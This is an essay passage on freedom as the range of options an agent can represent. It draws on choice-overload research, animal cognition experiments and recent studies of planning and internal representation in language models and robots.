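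Losing an option once may reduce freedom only slightly. Cyr discusses John Maier's distinction between having an option now and having a general ability, which means having the option in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. Rachel can't speak Mandarin while her mouth is numb from novocaine, but she still has the general ability to speak it. Similarly, Jones still has the general ability to vote against roads if on most such occasions nobody like Black is present. But if Black had watched over every decision of Jones's life, ready to prevent any departure from a single course, Jones would have lost these general abilities. He might still be responsible for everything he did, yet he would have far less freedom than other people.

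### Being worse off and being less free

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argued that a rational person can sometimes prefer to have fewer options. Choosing takes time and information, and other people can hold someone responsible for her choice or pressure her to choose as they would like. If the cafeteria stays open for the holiday, the student's parents may ask why she didn't take the extra shifts, but nobody could blame her for not working there if it closed. She may reasonably wish it had closed, because having the option makes her worse off. It does not make her less free, unless the pressure is so great that she can no longer refuse.

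Psychologists have studied whether too many options make people worse off, an effect they call *choice overload*. In a well-known experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a supermarket tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60 per cent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger one bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. So about 2 in every 100 passers-by bought jam when there were 24 to choose from, and 12 in every 100 did when there were 6. In another of their experiments, people who chose a chocolate from 30 rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs at 6.3.

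Later studies often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, where a positive value means overload. The jam experiment had a *d* of 0.77 and the chocolate experiment 0.88, but the average across all results was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.09 to 0.12. An attempt to repeat the jam experiment in a German supermarket found no overload.

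An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, people chose from either 4 or 16 chocolates. Those without an ideal chocolate in mind showed overload (*d* = 0.72), while those with one did better with more options (*d* = -0.36). *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that affect overload: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. After accounting for these factors, it found a statistically significant overall effect. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt) also found evidence of overload and of conditions that affect it. These analyses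 suggest that more options make people worse off in some circumstances but not in general.

Having only one option can be worse than having many. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose among 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered only one. They also seemed more likely to practise an exercise.

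These studies mostly measured satisfaction, regret and whether people chose anything, which aren't measures of freedom. A shopper who looks at 24 jams and buys none may have decided she doesn't need jam. The jams are also so similar that, on Sripada's account, the larger display adds very little to her latitude.

Overload does reduce freedom if it prevents someone from deciding. According to UCLA Anderson Review, people who expect to regret a choice may delay or abandon it. Suppose the student has thought of 30 ways to spend her holiday and is still comparing them when it ends. She has spent the week in her dormitory without choosing to, and her evaluations of the other options had no effect on what she did. She would have been freer with only three options if she could have decided among them by Monday.

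## Ranking animals and humans by the alternatives they represent

An agent has to be able to represent several options before it can have too many. A moth circling a lamp presumably has no other course in mind, so it never dithers as the student does over her 30 plans. Several writers have described levels between the moth and the student, and psychologists have run experiments to find out where particular animals belong. The rankings mostly agree about the top and the bottom, but animals in the middle are harder to place because an animal can often succeed at a task without representing the alternatives that a person would represent.

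### Dennett's four creatures

Daniel Dennett set out his ranking in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He holds that behaviour improves when something produces variants, tests them and keeps the ones that work. He sorts creatures by where the testing happens. Suppose each kind of creature comes to a creek too deep to wade.

Darwinian creatures act as their genes prepare them to. Some wade into the creek and drown while others stay on the bank, and the next generation descends from those that stayed. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learns by trial and error within its own lifetime. It wades in, struggles out and avoids the creek from then on. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, imagines wading in, foresees the trouble and looks for another way across. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist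 Richard Gregory, also learns from what others have found out, especially through language, so it can ask someone where the bridge is.

Alternatives exist at all four levels, but Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures need not represent any. The alternatives are spread across different individuals in the Darwinian case and across different times in the Skinnerian one. Either kind of creature could have a wide range of behaviour without ever holding two options in mind. If freedom grows with represented options, it therefore begins with Popperian creatures. Gregorian creatures can represent more options because they don't have to invent them all. The student, for example, knows about medical school only because other people have told her about it.

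A purely Skinnerian rat would also have trouble with the control condition. If the rat saw someone move the food to the left, it would keep turning right until enough unrewarded trips had changed its habit. To turn left at once, it would have to use what it had just learned about the outcome.

Dennett sometimes requires only that a Popperian creature use information from its surroundings to filter its actions before trying them, which would include fish and many other animals. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that this standard is too low. Even an animal that has merely learned that one event follows another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that food followed a bell, can do this. He thinks a Popperian creature should work out what an action would lead to before doing it. He thinks people meet this standard and some mammals and birds may, but it is not clear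 that any of those animals do.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls his four creatures caricatures and describes cases that fall between them. A rat that falls ill once after eating something will avoid the taste from then on. Experimenters can easily fool the rat because it relies on the taste and has no wider understanding of what made it ill, even though its behavior looks like the work of an inner model. Dennett suggests that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by an immediate feeling of attraction or disgust. People do something similar when they dismiss an idea because they immediately find it distasteful.

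### Tomasello's four agents

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello pays more attention to how agents decide and supervise themselves. *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) starts from the idea that evolution cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms instead pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the circumstances, and check whether the attempt is working. Tomasello describes four types of agent and traces each to a group of human ancestors.

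Goal-directed agents appeared among early vertebrates. The book's living example is a lizard, which deals with one opportunity at a time and either acts on it or doesn't. Intentional agents appeared among early mammals. A squirrel can imagine several possible actions and choose one before it moves. The early great apes were rational agents, who also partly understood why events happen and monitored their own decisions, so they could reconsider one that was going badly. Humans became socially normative agents, who form goals together and hold themselves and one another to shared standards. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, each new form brought more complex planning, decision-making and control over behaviour.

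| Agent | What it adds | Alternatives it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour shaped by natural selection | None needed |
| Skinnerian | Learning from reward and punishment | None needed |
| Popperian | Testing actions in an inner model | Actions it has thought of |
| Gregorian | Thinking tools taken from others | Also actions others have thought of |
| Goal-directed | Pursuing a goal and checking progress | One action, to take or leave |
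| Intentional | Comparing imagined actions | Several actions |
| Rational | Grasp of causes, monitoring of decisions | Also ways of deciding |
| Socially normative | Shared goals and standards | Also joint actions |

Dennett and Tomasello draw the important line in roughly the same place, Dennett between trying actions out and imagining them, and Tomasello between considering one action and considering several. But the label "goal-directed" can mislead. Tomasello already counts the lizard as goal-directed, whereas *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022), which builds on his work, places "goal-directed control" among mammals. That paper takes the term from research on learning, where it usually means choosing an action because of the outcome one expects and how much one values it. The lizard may pursue a goal without choosing its actions in this way.

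Tomasello's last step removes some options and adds others. Gonzalez-Cabrera describes a norm among the Hadza of northern Tanzania that only men who have become big-game hunters may eat certain cuts of meat and perform a certain dance. The norm denies everyone else that meat, but it also gives a young man a status to aim for that could not exist without it. Gonzalez-Cabrera doubts that apes represent norms of this kind. Female chimpanzees that join a new group do adopt its way of cracking nuts, but evidence that apes punish those who wrong a third party is hard to find.

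In Sripada's account, latitude comes in degrees, so his scale can compare two agents on the same rung of a ladder, such as the student and a classmate who finds it hard to imagine the future. It also ranks a Popperian creature that mentally tests 50 ways of cracking the same nut below a person considering two careers. But a continuous scale can hide a difference that the ladders show. Going from one option to two makes choice possible, which is a bigger change than adding a 31st option to an existing choice among 30.

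### McCarthy's ape and the six baffles

McCarthy's criterion for free will is the ability to compare the consequences of alternative actions, which is close to the line that Dennett and Tomasello draw. He proposed an experiment to test whether apes meet it. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize hits a baffle and bounces either to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter resets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus.

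With one baffle, the ape could succeed by learning a rule, such as pushing right whenever the baffle leans left. McCarthy therefore suggested a series of six baffles, each with two positions, which gives 64 settings. The ape would practise on 32 of them. If it then handled the other 32 without further trial and error, he thought it reasonable to conclude that it could predict how the prize would bounce. This split guards against the animal equivalent of his lookup table, since an ape that had memorised 32 answers would have none for the remaining settings.

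Luck would be easy to rule out, because an ape that guessed would get about 16 of the 32 new settings right, and would get 22 or more right only about one time in 40. A bigger worry is that the ape could rely on a simple cue. If one baffle's position predicted the outcome in 28 of the 32 settings, an ape that watched only that baffle would score 28. The experimenter would need a layout in which no such cue works. For instance, if turning any baffle sent the prize to the opposite side, the correct push would depend on whether the number of turned baffles was odd or even, and an ape that watched only five of the six would do no better than chance.

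Success in a well-designed version would be good evidence that the ape could foresee the result of a push, but weaker evidence that it compared two pushes. If exactly one push delivers the prize, the ape need only work out whether pushing left would deliver it, then push left if so and right if not. Researchers could test for comparison by using two prizes of different sizes, with settings in which either push might bring the ape something. The ape would then have to know where both pushes led to choose the better one consistently.

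Success also would not show that the ape could construct options, because the lever supplies both. Failure would be even harder to interpret, since an ape might compare the consequences of climbing two trees and still lose track of a prize that bounces six times. McCarthy allowed that apes might not ordinarily compare consequences but could learn to.

### Two paths in a rat's brain

Researchers can also look for alternatives in an animal's brain activity. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded 1,756 hippocampal cells from 12 rats in a maze with a central path that forked into a left and a right arm. Nothing in the maze marked the correct arm, so the rats had to work it out. As a rat ran towards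 the fork, cells for both arms sometimes fired. The rat would enter only one arm, so activity for the other represented a future that would not happen.

Activity representing the left arm of the fork alternated with activity representing the right arm, each filling one cycle of about 125 milliseconds, or about eight cycles a second. A rat running at 50 centimetres a second covers only about 6 centimetres in one cycle. The researchers found 141 stretches in which the represented arm changed on at least four successive cycles. Such stretches were less common when they shuffled the order of the cycles, and 93 of the 141 were individually unlikely to be due to chance. Cells were also more likely to fire only on every other cycle when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back.

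*Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a review of this and related work, suggests that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, rather than only replaying the past or predicting the future. On this view, the rat would look rather like the student, only much faster. But Kay and colleagues found that the activity did not reliably predict which arm a rat would enter. According to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*, some cycles even represented turning back, which the rat did not seem to need to consider at that moment.

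A simpler explanation has since emerged. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with much of its information about space, sweeps ahead of a moving rat, first to one side and then to the other. The alternation also occurs during sleep. It may sample the surrounding space in a way that does not depend on the animal's experience. If so, a rat at a fork would show activity for the left arm and then the right even if it were considering neither.

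In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) tested this idea with a simulation. Their simulated sweeps pointed 20 degrees to the left or right of the direction of travel and ignored the walls of the maze. They decoded the activity in the usual way, by matching it to positions along the maze, so a sweep that veered left into empty space looked like a visit to the left arm. They also reanalysed recordings from rats and found the same alternation when a rat was returning from an arm, and even at corners where it could turn only one way.

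Alternation at a fork is therefore weak evidence that a rat is comparing two options, but these signals may still be related to decisions. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* cites earlier findings that sweeps respond to places an animal needs to avoid and reach further when a reward is further away. The recordings from foraging rats described earlier are stronger evidence, because activity for each path reflected the path's value and predicted what the rat did next. Based on this evidence, rats probably do compare options.

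### Saving tools for later

A rat at a fork is seconds away from its reward. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) tested whether animals can plan for a more distant future. Their subjects were five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. On each trial, an ape could see the baited apparatus but not reach it, and it had access to two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. It then had to leave for a waiting room, and keepers removed whatever it left behind. An hour later it could return, and it could get the food if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

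The apes took and kept suitable tools more often than expected by chance. Apes could still succeed when the researchers extended the delay to 14 hours, which required keeping the tool overnight. Apes could also succeed without seeing the apparatus while choosing a tool.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) obtained similar results with five ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone and, in another task, to trade a token with a person for food. Later, when the box or person was absent, they could pick one object from a tray that held the stone or token among useless objects. The box or person returned 15 minutes later. The ravens chose and used the right object on nearly 80 per cent of trials, and did at least as well when the delay was 17 hours. Wild ravens neither use tools regularly nor barter,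 so instinct is unlikely to explain their success.

In *Flexible Planning in Ravens?* (2017), Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf suggested an alternative explanation that involves no foresight. During training, the stone and the token had repeatedly led to food and the useless objects had not, so the birds may have come to value the stone and the token in their own right. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated a learner that only attached value to objects and actions that had led to reward. The simulation reproduced the pattern of results from both ravens and apes.

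The simulation shows that such learning could be enough, but it doesn't show that ravens lack foresight. A fairer test would offer two objects that had led to food equally often, only one of which would be useful the next day. Even a raven that passed might represent just one future, the one in which the box comes back. Planning further ahead is different from representing more alternatives, and these experiments mostly concern planning.

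Another experiment comes closer to testing whether animals can construct options. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to look for fruit on windy days. Or it could realise that it might shake the branch itself, an option it had never tried or seen another animal try. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2014 study in which Taylor and colleagues gave a similar puzzle to New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food but, unlike two-year-old children, did not find the new action that would solve the puzzle.

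### Apes and children at a forked tube

In *Children's and Apes' Preparatory Responses to Two Mutually Exclusive Possibilities*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) used a simpler apparatus to test whether children and apes could take account of two possible futures at once. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of the two lower openings. A child or ape who understands that it could come out of either will put a hand under each, because covering only one would catch the reward about half the time.

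Redshaw and Suddendorf tested 90 children aged two to four and eight great apes. None of the youngest children covered both openings on the first trial, while most of the four-year-olds did. The apes behaved like the youngest children and usually covered one. Some apes and two-year-olds occasionally covered both, but they often went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf concluded that the ability develops during the preschool years, and they found no evidence of it in apes.

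But a child who covers only one opening might know that the reward could fall on either side and simply not think of using both hands. Esra Turan-Küçük and Melissa Kibbe (2024) tested this explanation by giving three-year-olds ready-made ways of catching the reward, so that they only had to choose one. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Three-year-olds' ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities is limited primarily by their representations of possible plans, not possible events*. In the terms used here, the children had more difficulty constructing an option than seeing that the future was open.

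Apes may also do better when the task suits them. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Jan Engelmann, Christoph Völter and colleagues gave chimpanzees two pieces of food to protect from a human competitor. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when the person might try to steal either one than when they could tell which one was the target. Protecting both pieces is the same kind of precaution as putting a hand under each opening of the tube, so the failure of eight apes at the tube no longer looks like good evidence that apes in general can't take such precautions.

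### One outcome at a time

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020), in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, complicate these results by distinguishing two ways of representing possibility. An agent with a *minimal* representation simulates one way things could turn out and treats the result as a fact. An agent with a *modal* representation marks an outcome as merely possible, so it can take account of several incompatible outcomes at once. At the forked tube, a child with only minimal representations imagines the reward coming out on the left and covers the left. She leaves the other opening uncovered because she doesn't expect the reward to come out there.

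The two kinds of agent would behave differently in a task with three cups. An experimenter hides one coin in a cup that stands alone and another in one of a pair of cups, without showing which. A player who may choose one cup should choose the lone cup, because it certainly holds a coin, while each of the others has only an even chance. Someone who picked at random would choose the lone cup a third of the time. Someone with minimal representations would imagine the second coin in, say, the left-hand cup of the pair and treat that as settled. She would then think two cups were certain to hold a coin, and would choose the lone cup about half the time. Someone who represented both possibilities would choose it every time. Very young children often choose it little more than half the time, as Leahy and Carey's account predicts.

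The chimpanzees that protected both pieces of food may still have had only minimal representations. A chimpanzee could imagine the thief reaching for the left piece, treat that as a real threat and guard the piece, then do the same for the right. It would protect both pieces without representing the two thefts as alternatives. Engelmann and colleagues claim only that their results raise the possibility that chimpanzees represent different possible worlds. The rats' brain activity, which represented one maze arm per cycle, would also fit a simulator that handles one path at a time.

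McCarthy's formulas suggest that choosing doesn't require the more demanding kind of representation. Greedy John could work out what one action would earn him, store that figure, do the same for the other action, and choose the action that earns more. He never has to think of either outcome as merely possible. An animal could choose between two paths in the same way by simulating them in turn, as long as it keeps some record of how good each one was and doesn't mistake the last simulation for what will happen.

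But some options do require modal representation. The student might apply to medical school and keep painting in case she doesn't get in. This plan makes sense only if she can treat acceptance and rejection as alternative ways the future might go. It is also hard to see how she could regret not having painted, or count painting among the things she could have done, if she had never represented it as possible.

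Leahy and Carey's distinction therefore adds a step that neither ladder contains. An agent can test actions in its head, and so be Popperian, before it can represent several outcomes as merely possible. If their account of young children is right, a two-year-old cannot yet represent outcomes this way. But she is already learning a language and picking up other people's ideas, so she seems to have reached Dennett's fourth and highest level before finishing the third.

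### A profile instead of a rank

The evidence from other animals doesn't fit a simple ranking either. Godfrey-Smith thinks a ladder describes the early stages well. Every animal known to learn from reward and punishment also seems able to learn that one event predicts another, but the reverse is not true. He thinks the later stages are more like a network. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to objects of new sizes. They can also find their way home with something like a map and learn from one another, but he suspects that they lack a rich notion of cause. Tortoises and stingrays can learn by imitation, though they are not known for being social. An animal can therefore learn from others without being able to test actions in its head, so learning from others need not be the last stage, although Dennett's tower puts it there.

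One response is to replace ranking with a list of requirements. Yudanin (2020), in *Animal Choice and Human Freedom*, proposes five for a free entity: alternatives it can carry out, imagination, activity in the world, self-control and conscious intention. He argues that some animals can choose, but treats human freedom as a distinct form that depends on language. The list makes it clear which entities qualify as free, but it is less useful for comparing two animals that fall short in different ways.

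Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, give up the single scale altogether. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, describe an agent by its profile across seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

1. Representation: detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
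2. Goal-directedness: having goals or values and using its resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: assigning an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on that or some other basis.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming sequences of actions and carrying them out.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
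7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva ranks low on the seven capacities. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner also ranks low, but its strengths are different. It can learn a map of a room by wandering around it, start up from time to time to check for dust, and switch itself on or off accordingly, but people decided what it is for. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as one remembers how limited it is. Humans have all seven capacities to a high degree, along with others such as episodic memory, self-reflection, an understanding of other minds and the ability to regulate themselves by norms.

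Profiles fit the animal evidence much better than rungs do, but they leave most pairs of agents without an overall ranking. One agent outranks another only if it scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on some, which is McCarthy's inclusion rule applied to capacities. If scores on the seven capacities were unrelated and there were no ties, one agent would score higher on all of them in only 1 of every 64 pairs. In practice, more pairs than that will be comparable because the capacities tend to go together. For example, an agent that represents very little can't plan much either. A human outranks a sponge larva on any reasonable scoring, but it may be that neither a bee nor a tortoise outranks the other.

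Freedom may not depend equally on all seven. If it grows with the options one can represent, then representation and planning matter most, and a two-year-old who covers only one opening of the tube may be no better at these than an ape. She is already well ahead of the ape in language and in learning from other people, and these will later supply most of her options. Whether she is freer now depends on whether one counts the options she can represent today or those she is still developing the ability to represent.

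## What current AI systems can represent and plan

AI systems have uneven profiles too, which can be described using Sripada's five attributes: hierarchical planning, a long planning horizon, metarepresentation, creativity and technology. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested something close to each of these in AI systems, mostly in language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some tests look only at a system's output, while others examine or alter its internal activity. Output alone may not reveal how a system chooses, since McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs made identical moves although only one of them compared its options.

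### Long plans and subgoals

Early language models failed at even simple planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, since updated) report that newer ones can compete with specialised planning software. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, written in a formal language that lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. One type, Blocksworld, involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Its largest problems have 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a checking program rejected any plan that didn't work.

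They also ran every problem with all object and action names replaced by random strings. This makes no difference to planning software, but a model that relied on familiar words would do much worse.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best specialised planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
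| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a problem type from its structure, even with random names. In its written reasoning, it might identify a puzzle about pushing boxes as Sokoban, for example, so it may have drawn on solutions to similar problems in its training data. But it recognised only four of the eight types. Its total fell from 104 to 97 on those four and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised, so recognition does not explain most of its success.

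The models also wrote some very long plans, including several with more than 200 steps and one by GPT-5 with 1,729. But a long plan isn't necessarily hierarchical, since it can be a list of steps without any larger units. The best evidence of hierarchy in this study comes from Gemini's written reasoning. In Blocksworld, the model often decided to put every block on the table first and then build the required stacks from scratch. This plan has two subgoals, but it is crude because it takes apart stacks that were already correct.

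Robots provide a harder test because a robot's actions can fail. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes trials in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots in 12 sets of simulated tasks and on 8 real robot configurations. The model did very well at handling objects on a table. It did worst on long household and navigation tasks, which required tracking many subgoals. The researchers found that losing track of progress was a general weakness. In one trial setting, for example, the model opened a refrigerator and left it open.

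One arrangement in these trials was explicitly hierarchical. A smaller program proposed movements, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed and corrected them before the robot carried them out. The robot performed better than when either system worked without this review, but the arrangement used a lot of computing. Engineers designed this division of labour, so its success is weaker evidence that the model can organise its own plans into levels.

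### Candidate rhymes

A system can find a long plan without representing any alternative to it. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so a model could succeed by constructing just one. The best-known evidence that a language model represents alternatives in advance comes from poetry.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

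To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model that was easier to interpret. The copy contained 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Those features might still have had no effect on what the model wrote, so the researchers altered them in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model became more likely to end the line with "habit", and the words before it changed to fit. When they suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", the model became more likely to write "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect anywhere except at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end on the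 added word in 70 per cent of cases.

These results show that the model represented at least two candidate endings and that these representations affected what it wrote, so in that respect it had a small option set. They don't show that it compared the lines each ending would lead to, as greedy John compares two sums of money. "Rabbit" may simply have been more strongly active than "habit" from the start. That would be closer to how options come to mind in Morris and colleagues' model than to how people then choose among them.

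The evidence also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they describe are among these successes.

### How common this kind of planning is

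Later studies disagree about whether other models do the same. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added this difference at one position near the end of a new first line. The model then tended to end the second line with the other rhyme. In one example, the ending changed from "true joy will sing" to "a golden light".

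Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. They took second lines that models had written, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to complete them without the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even small ones.

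Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion after testing whether models store a rhyme in advance or look back at the end of the first line when they need it. They replaced a model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, it had almost no effect, and the models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three models, including the two that weren't using that information.

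The result for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78 per cent. Even so, it shows why researchers have to intervene on the models' activity, since reading it alone would have led them to credit all three models with the same plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose that a model plans a word if it has an internal representation that causes it both to write that word later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. They tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" rather than "a", a model has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet. The model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest models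 always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made models less likely to write "an", and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

On couplets, the same models failed the second condition because they often identified a rhyme in advance but did not write towards it. This conflicts with the claim that such planning is universal. The disagreement may come partly from where each group intervened. Changing activity at the last word of the first line can alter which sound the model rhymes with, but this leaves open how the model then finds a rhyme. That explanation works less well for the lines that models finished without seeing the first line, since those lines already pointed towards a particular rhyme. It seems safe to conclude only that some models prepare a word several words ahead, and researchers don't yet agree on how many do.

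### The path a model doesn't take

A rhyme is only a word, while most accounts of freedom concern courses of action. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for the action a model had rejected. In an experiment resembling the rat at the fork, a model was given a description of two branching routes, A and B, with rewards at the end, and answered with the letter of the better one. Sion used a *probe*, a small program trained to extract information from a model's internal activity. The probe was tested on whether it could use the activity just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, the second stop on the route the model was about to reject.

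Each description came in two versions that differed in the rejected route, and the probe succeeded only if it was right about both. Random guessing would succeed in about 2.8 per cent of pairs (1 in 36), and the probe succeeded in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs. A comparison program that used only a few simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5 per cent. In a follow-up where guessing would give 50 per cent, a different test reached 52.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

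In an earlier check, the model, Gemma-4-31B, chose the better route in 48 of 60 problems of the same depth. It therefore chose reasonably well, although the probe found no trace of the rejected route. Sion does not conclude that there was no trace, and there is good reason for caution, because the probe struggled to recover some labels that were printed in the prompt.

A successful probe would not have settled the matter either. In another analysis, Sion found that a program could sometimes name the stop on the rejected route by identifying the one on the chosen route and eliminating it. Taking that success as evidence that the model represented the rejected route would be like mistaking a rat's alternating left and right sweeps for a comparison of two arms. Sion reports that Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) did find information about correct but unused continuations in models' internal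 activity. But being able to read that information doesn't show that the models considered those continuations or that the continuations influenced their answers.

Alternatives are easier to find in models that write out their reasoning before they act. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning, inserted the action it currently ranked second, and made it choose. In 201 cases, this action differed from the one the model would otherwise have taken. The model always switched to the inserted action when it had given its original choice a probability below 70 per cent, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 95 per cent.

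The written options therefore affect what such a model does. However, the model switched easily, which counts against seeing this as deliberation. If the student leaned strongly towards painting, she would not usually go to the beach just because someone mentioned it. A model that does so may be following the latest suggestion in its own text rather than weighing two options. A model that merely followed suggestions would fail the control condition, but this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

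### Why a task horizon is not a planning horizon

People sometimes cite the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete as evidence of how far ahead they plan. The usual source is METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon (here, its task horizon) as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates this using over a hundred software tasks.

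Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

```
Chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(b × (log2 t - log2 h)))

t = time a human expert needs for the task
h = the model's 50% task horizon
b = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
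```

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is one half. The horizon at higher reliability is always shorter. For example, if a model had a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and b were 0.6, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 3.2 hours.

In January, METR (2026) published new horizon estimates for 14 models, including 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20 per cent. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

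A planning horizon is how far into the future an agent can represent events when it plans, and none of these numbers measures that. The student can decide in a minute to book a vaccination for ten years from now, which is a short task with a long planning horizon. Conversely, a system could complete programming work that would take a human 16 hours by repeatedly running the program and correcting the next error, without representing anything beyond that correction.

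When researchers allowed GPT-6 Astra ten times the usual number of steps on a set of robot tasks called RoboDojo, its success rate roughly tripled to 81.9 per cent, largely because it detected failed movements and tried again. This ability to recover from mistakes is valuable, but it is different from the ability to foresee them.

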